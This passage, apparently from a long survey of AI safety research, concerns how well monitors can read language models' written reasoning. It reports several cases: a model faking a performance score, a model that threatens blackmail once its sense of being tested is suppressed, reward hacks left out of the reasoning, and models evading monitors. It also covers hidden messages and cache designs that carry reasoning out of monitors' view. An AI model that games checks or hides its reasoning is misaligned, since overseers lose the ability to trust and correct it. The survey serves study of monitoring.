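| Lasting memory made of activations | No limit based on L, T and D |

In an ordinary transformer, T appears only inside a logarithm, but in a recurrent network it appears on its own, so hidden computation can keep growing as the text gets longer. Feeding vectors back into the model, as Coconut does, multiplies the depth of one pass by the number of hidden steps. Taking 1,000 steps would therefore give 1,000 times the depth, unless researchers could read the vectors well enough to count them as text.

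Looped transformers are a milder case. A model that runs all its layers k times before each token is k times as deep. Running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as a 120-layer model, so the design isn't a problem in itself. The concern is that developers can add loops much more easily than layers.

Mamba and DeltaNet models usually pass a hidden state from token to token, but this adds less depth than one would expect. The updates to that state are simple enough to combine in pairs, like the instructions in the permutation problem, so a fairly shallow circuit can produce the same result. Redwood Research therefore counts these models as adding a moderate amount of depth.

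#### Shared attention caches

A looped model can also escape the limit through the way it stores its attention data. A transformer caches the attention keys and values from each position so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Normally each layer has its own part of the cache, so layer 5 can only read what layer 5 saved at earlier tokens. A looped model would normally need separate space for each loop, but its designers may save memory by letting several loops share a slot.

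Suppose the model runs ten loops per token but has only five cache slots. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 saved. On the next token, loop 1 reads the data that loop 6 saved for the previous token, so information has moved from a late loop to an early one without passing through the text. That information can go through five more loops, enter the cache again and move on to the next token. After 100 tokens, this path could be about 500 loops long, although no token had more than ten. The developers of Huginn-0125, one of the looped models that Wang and Reid studied, describe a scheme of this kind and note that it makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

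In such a model, the text could be filler while the reasoning went through the cache. The text still provably determines the activations, but this no longer helps, because reproducing them from the text would take a computation that gets longer with every token.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The statement, as quoted by Redwood Research, doesn't specify whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole response. It rules out a long hidden path through the cache only if he meant the depth for a whole response between readable tokens. There is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache in this way.

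### Redwood's measure and its disclosure proposal

Redwood Research's version of the measure, called NLS depth, sets rules for which points in a model count as readable, a choice that Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to the user. A point counts only if pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code. It doesn't count if the model uses new tokens or vectors that had no meaning in pre-training, or if developers have altered the model so that ordinary tokens encode something else, such as its activations.

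The rules are meant to be applied before training starts, so the written reasoning still counts as readable, and the depth stays low, even if ordinary training garbles the text. Redwood accepts this odd consequence. A rule that required legible text would be closer to what people care about, but a company couldn't check in advance whether it would comply, and it might be tempted to train the text to look clean.

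For a standard transformer, NLS depth is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where d is the length of the activation vectors, S is the number of tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. GPT-3 has 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and a context of 2,048 tokens, so its depth is about 96 × (56 + 11 + 17), or 8,064.

By Redwood's count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly, roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the number of active parameters. On current trends, Redwood expects depth to double every three or four years. Running a model's layers twice would double it immediately.

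The measure can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because every layer repeats a small normalisation many times, which adds 12,200 to its total. Each of these calculations takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't contain any reasoning worth worrying about. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition of the measure and is more concerned about Kimi-K3, whose high score comes from DeltaNet layers that do take part in the model's thinking.

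A week after OpenAI released Astra's system card, Redwood Research published its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). It asked AI companies to regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification, and to share their evidence on how architecture and training affect monitoring so that independent experts can check it. Redwood also wanted companies to publish a policy on designs that allow much more hidden reasoning, including how they would weigh performance against the loss of oversight.

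The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Redwood wants prototypes included because it is easier to abandon a design early. Verifiers could interview employees without seeing the architecture, and employees would have a way to report false statements to the verifiers. Companies could give depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated the same way, which would remove much of the uncertainty about how to simplify the circuit.

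Measuring depth alone would miss some of Redwood's concerns. Agents that passed parts of their attention caches to one another could communicate without text while adding little to the measured depth. The proposal therefore also asks companies to say whether their agents share memories or messages as activations. As an additional or alternative measure, it suggests tracking whether a model's ability without written reasoning grows faster than its overall ability.

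### What the model has to write

The theorems require a model to write something, but the text in their proofs would be almost useless to a reader. In Li and colleagues' construction, the chain is a string of 0s and 1s, one for each gate in a circuit. In Merrill and Sabharwal's, each token encodes a change in a machine's state. Both chains contain the whole computation, but a reader couldn't make sense of them without knowing which circuit or machine the model was following.

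Real chains of thought are mostly in ordinary language, but a reader may still not see everything in them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text without any reader being able to detect them, and they expect that deliberate training would eventually produce models that do this.

The text can also leave out a lot. Between one token and the next, a model can do as much computation as its layers allow, and it only needs to write down what later passes can't work out again. A model with more layers can therefore leave out more. Redwood argues that the plans people fear most, such as setting up a hidden copy of a model inside a company, probably take many steps that depend on earlier ones. It accepts that a model could do some harmful things without much reasoning. Deciding to mislead a user, for example, might take only a few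 layers.

The theorems don't carry over directly to everyday tasks, for two reasons. First, they concern methods that are right for every input, however long. A model that only has to be right most of the time, on inputs of ordinary length, can often use a rule of thumb that takes far fewer steps. Second, nobody knows how much serial computation most practical tasks need. It takes seconds to calculate an upper bound on the serial computation a model can do without writing anything down, but there is no matching lower bound for a task such as planning a cyberattack, so we can't yet use the theory to identify which plans a model would have to write down.

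## What can be learned by reading the written reasoning

Researchers can also test how much the written reasoning reveals about a model's behaviour by giving it to a monitor, usually another language model, and checking what the monitor can work out. Monitors do well when the behaviour took many steps of reasoning, and much worse when it came from something brief, such as a hint in the question. The newest models are harder to monitor than those of a year ago.

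*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways that monitoring can fail. The text may lack the relevant information, the information may be present but hard to understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. A more capable monitor might make sense of awkward text and make fewer mistakes, but it can't recover information that the model never wrote.

### Why monitoring might work

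Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on both necessity and propensity. A model may be unable to plan a complex cyberattack without writing down some of the plan. Even when a model could do something harmful without writing, it may mention it anyway, because it usually writes about what it is doing. Models that cheated in training or obeyed instructions planted on a website have written things like "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Much of this evidence may reflect propensity rather than necessity, since deciding to cheat takes very little computation.

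If a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, and the text contains no sign of the task, the model probably didn't do it. If the model can do the task without writing out its reasoning, a transcript with no sign of misbehaviour is only weak evidence of good behaviour. Monitoring can catch misbehaviour in both cases, but it can support a claim that a model is safe only in the first. Even then, Korbak and colleagues warn that the model might write out the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations.

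Redwood Research thinks that many of the worst harms would take a lot of reasoning but that some might not. People increasingly and routinely give AI systems access to important things, and an agent that already controls a company's payments doesn't need an elaborate plan to misuse them.

#### How training can remove the evidence

Korbak and colleagues expected that training could make a model less likely to write down its reasoning. Developers might reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive. Training on the final answer could also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both.

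Google measured the effect of direct pressure in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. They concern reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. The share of cases in which the model's reasoning gave no sign of the hack rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning.

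In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. The pressure therefore probably taught the model to stop mentioning hacking, even though it continued to hack.

### OpenAI's evaluations

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The property may be bad, such as deception, or harmless, such as which theorem the model used. The team built 13 evaluations, using three designs and 24 environments in total.

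| Design | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the model's environment, such as adding a hint | Whether the change affected the model's behaviour |
| Process | Choose problems with only a few possible solution methods, which experts list | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome-property | Choose tasks where they can measure a property of the result, such as whether the code cheats | Whether the result has that property |

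The main score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same score, defines it as

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0.

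The score can give very different monitors the same result. A monitor that decides by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A monitor that catches only a quarter of real cases but never raises a false alarm also scores 0.25, although its alarms would be far more useful.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions and final outputs. OpenAI concludes that most leading reasoning models of the time could be monitored fairly well, but not perfectly. The clearest exception was very low monitorability on Scruples, a test of whether models change their judgement to please the user. One would expect this if agreeing with the user takes no calculation, so the model doesn't need to write anything out.

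#### Longer reasoning

Models that wrote more were easier to monitor. This may be partly because a longer text gives a monitor more chances to find something useful, whether or not the model needed every extra step.

The team also asked the model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and gave the monitor the new reasoning. This improved the monitor's predictions, especially when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the question and not the reasoning behind it, so the reasoning contained more of the relevant information than the replies to the user.

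These results are preliminary, and it is unclear where the new information came from. The original prompt, reasoning and answer were still in the model's context, so the model may have reread them and inferred what it had probably done, as an outside monitor could, instead of reporting something it had left out.

#### Training and model size

OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs, in which training rewards successful answers. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Two runs are not much evidence, and OpenAI acknowledges that much larger ones could have a different effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that the early improvement doesn't always occur and depends on the training data.

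Model size also affected how easy the reasoning was to monitor. OpenAI trained models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model means using more computing time and accepting slightly lower performance, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

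This fits the point that a deeper model can leave more out of its text. The evidence is limited because the team trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model didn't follow the trend.

#### Tests by other developers

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code, and corrected a statistical problem with the intervention tests. These tests are informative only on questions where the intervention changes the model's behaviour. If researchers choose those questions and score the monitor using the same responses, they tend to pick questions where the effect looks large by chance.

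The solution is to choose the questions with one set of responses and calculate the score with another, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains. Beam's developers sampled 30 responses to each question with the intervention and 30 without it.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied the released tests to DiffusionGemma, a version of Google's Gemma that produces text by diffusion, refining many tokens together instead of writing them one at a time. DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma, even though its reasoning was shorter on every evaluation. On the one public dataset that measures misbehaviour in the result, it never misbehaved, so there was nothing for a monitor to detect. OpenAI had expected this problem to become more common as models improve.

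### Hints that models use but don't mention

The best-known evidence against trusting written reasoning comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They added a hint suggesting an answer to a question and checked whether the model mentioned that the hint had influenced it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

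Some tests of written reasoning compare a model's answers with and without a hint in the prompt. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question but switches to C when the prompt contains "the answer is C". The hint presumably caused the switch. If the model then writes a justification for C that leaves out the hint, the reader gets a misleading account of why it chose C.

The rate varies a lot between studies and models. Barez and colleagues also describe a study by James Chua and Owain Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Reasoning training apparently makes models more likely to mention hints. But R1's results of 39% and 59% show that no single percentage describes how often a model does so.

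#### The case against treating the text as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning should count as an explanation only if it meets four conditions:

- Each step makes a difference to the conclusion.
- The conclusion depends on the steps.
- The steps include every important cause.
- The steps follow sound rules of reasoning.

The written reasoning can simplify the model's internal calculations and still explain the answer, as long as it correctly identifies the important causes and how they led to that answer.

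Unmentioned hints break the third condition and often the first two. In an earlier Anthropic study, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote a derivation that ended in 4. Tracing the model's internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. This is worse than leaving something out, because the written calculation was not how the model arrived at its answer.

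In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice prompts with examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position on the next question, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across a set of tasks. The models justified their wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the position.

Other examples are weaker evidence against monitoring. When a model silently corrects a wrong number in its working, a reader can spot the inconsistency. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a memorised pattern for numbers of about that size, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described the ordinary method of carrying digits. This example concerns explanations given after the answer, which a model doesn't use to reach it.

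Barez and colleagues also examined how much other researchers trust written reasoning. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought, from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument relied on the text being a true account of the model's computation. This was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI, 14 of 37 on autonomous systems, and 3 of 13 on law and finance. These samples are small, but a wrong explanation in these fields could do harm. A doctor might accept a diagnosis because the reasoning follows the textbook, when the model had relied on an irrelevant feature of the scan.

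#### Incomplete or unfaithful

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that failing a hint test can show that an account is incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model does many things in parallel, and a few sentences can't include them all. On questions that required several facts, many of the chains that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half in some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to reason at greater length.

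Barez and colleagues reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Whether that is right depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who needs to know why a model recommended an operation can't accept a text that omits the real reason, but a text that leaves out much of what happened may still contain enough evidence for someone looking for cheating to notice it. Barez and colleagues accept this and recommend continuing to use written reasoning for monitoring, so they disagree with supporters of monitoring less than their paper's title suggests.

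### Influences that take many steps to use

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, replied to the hint studies in August 2025 by making the hints harder to use. It gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model was using it.

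If the prompt for the pens problem includes a note that the answer is 5, the model can copy the 5 in a single forward pass without mentioning the note. If the note instead gives the answer as the remainder when 4,321 × 27 is divided by 13, a model that can't calculate this silently has to write some of the working. That working has nothing to do with pens, so a monitor would easily see where the answer came from.

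METR's result is compatible with Chen's because the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues mostly measured whether models include information they don't need to write down, while METR measured whether models can leave out information they do need to write down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites similar work by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who found that models have to reveal their reasoning when tasks are hard enough.

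There is some evidence of the same difference inside a model. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) studied how Qwen 3-4B judges whether a request for a music playlist is harmful or hateful. They found a direction in its activations that separates safe requests from unsafe ones. They then inserted a flawed step halfway through the model's reasoning and measured how far the activations moved along that direction in the following steps.

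The change lasted for many steps in the cases they call hard, but was small and soon disappeared in the easy ones. This is weaker support than it seems, because they classed a case as hard when flawed reasoning made the model's judgements worse, and a lasting internal change is unsurprising in cases chosen that way. The test does show that the model takes in the inserted text and carries its effect forward, which a change in the final answer alone would not reveal.

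#### One action or a pattern of behaviour

The two kinds of study also have different criteria for success. A hint test measures whether a particular piece of text mentions a particular cause. A monitor can read many transcripts and may only need to discover that a model tends to behave in a certain way.

If a model mentions a hint 25% of the time, a monitor that reads one transcript will miss it in three cases out of four. If the model uses hints in 20 transcripts and each has an independent 25% chance of mentioning them, the chance of at least one mention is

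1 − 0.75^20 ≈ 99.7%

A low rate of disclosure is a serious problem for a monitor that has to stop a single harmful action. It is less of a problem for researchers auditing a model before release, who might read 20 samples of its reasoning and need to find only one disclosure. This advantage depends on the omissions being independent. A model that had learned never to mention a certain kind of cheating could leave it out of all 20.

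METR's result also depends on how much the model can work out without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra can do far more maths this way than earlier models, so many clues that required written working in 2025, and therefore left evidence in the text, could now be as easy to use as "the answer is C".

### What the J-lens shows before the model writes

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for information that a text monitor would miss. Anthropic used the J-lens this way to audit its own models.

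In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant. It learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail that it never took. Early in the prompt, before the model had written anything, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional". As the model read about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail".

Anthropic then suppressed the J-lens directions for words related to being tested, including "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", and ran the test again. This time the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its earlier good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising that the situation was staged. Someone who read only its replies in the original test could have taken them as evidence that it would never blackmail anyone.

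The second case comes from a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's task was to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the file containing the score instead. While it typed the false figures, the J-lens showed "manipulation". At the sentence where it decided to make the edit, the lens showed "realistic", which Anthropic thinks probably reflects an intention to make the figures look plausible. A monitor could also have caught this from the model's actions, since the edit was visible. The lens added evidence that the model represented the edit as manipulation and had not misunderstood the task.

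The lens was most useful with a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the words "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" appeared in the model's J-space at the start of its response, even when its output looked unremarkable. None of these words appeared in the J-space of an unmodified model.

These cases show that a model's judgement about its situation can affect its behaviour even if the model doesn't write it down. But an active word such as "fake" could refer to an email, the whole scenario or something the model is about to write, so a researcher has to guess which from the context or test it with an intervention. Three chosen examples also can't show how often the lens would miss a hidden motive or raise a false alarm.

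A model may recognise that a scenario is staged and never mention it in the pages of reasoning that follow. This doesn't contradict the claim that long computations have to go through text, because recognising a staged scenario is a quick judgement, like agreeing with a user or copying a hint. That judgement can still determine what the model does for the rest of a long task.

### Where current models stand

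In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had little control over their written reasoning. They usually failed when asked to write it in a certain way, which suggested that they would also struggle to disguise it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more reasoning training or longer reasoning.

This changed in September with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better able to control its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. Shorter reasoning doesn't fully explain the difference, because Astra was harder to monitor even when it wrote about as much as the earlier model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths".

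OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in a code inside ordinary text, and suggests that the risk may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is the necessity argument again. It is reasonable, but many more tasks need little reasoning from Astra than from earlier models. Finding no hidden code is also weaker evidence than showing that the model can't use one.

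In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Part of that difference probably reflects a real improvement, since OpenAI also found Astra better at staying within its authority on other tests. But if the flags depended on what the models wrote in their reasoning, a model that writes less about its misbehaviour would receive fewer of them. OpenAI's measure of how often a model thinks about how it will be graded has a similar problem, because it counts only thoughts that appear in the written reasoning. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra system card six days after publishing it to emphasise this limitation.

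The successor models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted and reviewed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model also showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Together, these findings make a clean test result harder to interpret, because the model may be behaving well for the test without writing that in its reasoning.

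#### Why the trend may continue

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published a week before the GPT-6.2 card, examines how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Some architecture changes improved silent reasoning, as did lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning more accurate prediction of text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

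The finding about perplexity is the hardest to act on. Developers can avoid rewarding a model for tidy reasoning and can reject an architecture that hides too much, but predicting text more accurately is the main aim of pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post that collects evidence of the same relationship, asks every leading company to publish how its models' abilities without written reasoning change with perplexity.

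In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Outsiders have only partial information about how fast this is happening, because none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes all four indicators that *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends.

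#### Training models to be easier to read

Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. In a summary of *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. The measure is mutual information, which for a prompt X, reasoning C and output Y can be written as

I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

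H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the reader's uncertainty about the output after seeing only the prompt, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after also seeing the reasoning. If a model cheats on a task half the time, a reader who sees only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about whether it will cheat. Reading the reasoning removes that whole bit if it always reveals whether the model will cheat, and none of it if the reasoning looks the same either way.

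Rewarding a model based on a monitor's verdict can teach it to hide things from the monitor, and the method doesn't use that kind of reward. The team tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to avoid a monitor, and the third had changed after training on artificial documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

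However, written reasoning can be informative about a model's output without explaining it. If a model copied answer C from a hint and began its reasoning with "I will answer C", a reader would know the answer but not where it came from. Such reasoning would still help a monitor predict a harmful action, but it would not help a doctor who needs to know the reason for a diagnosis. Nobody has yet shown, either, that the gains would survive further training, deliberate attempts at evasion or continued improvement in silent reasoning.
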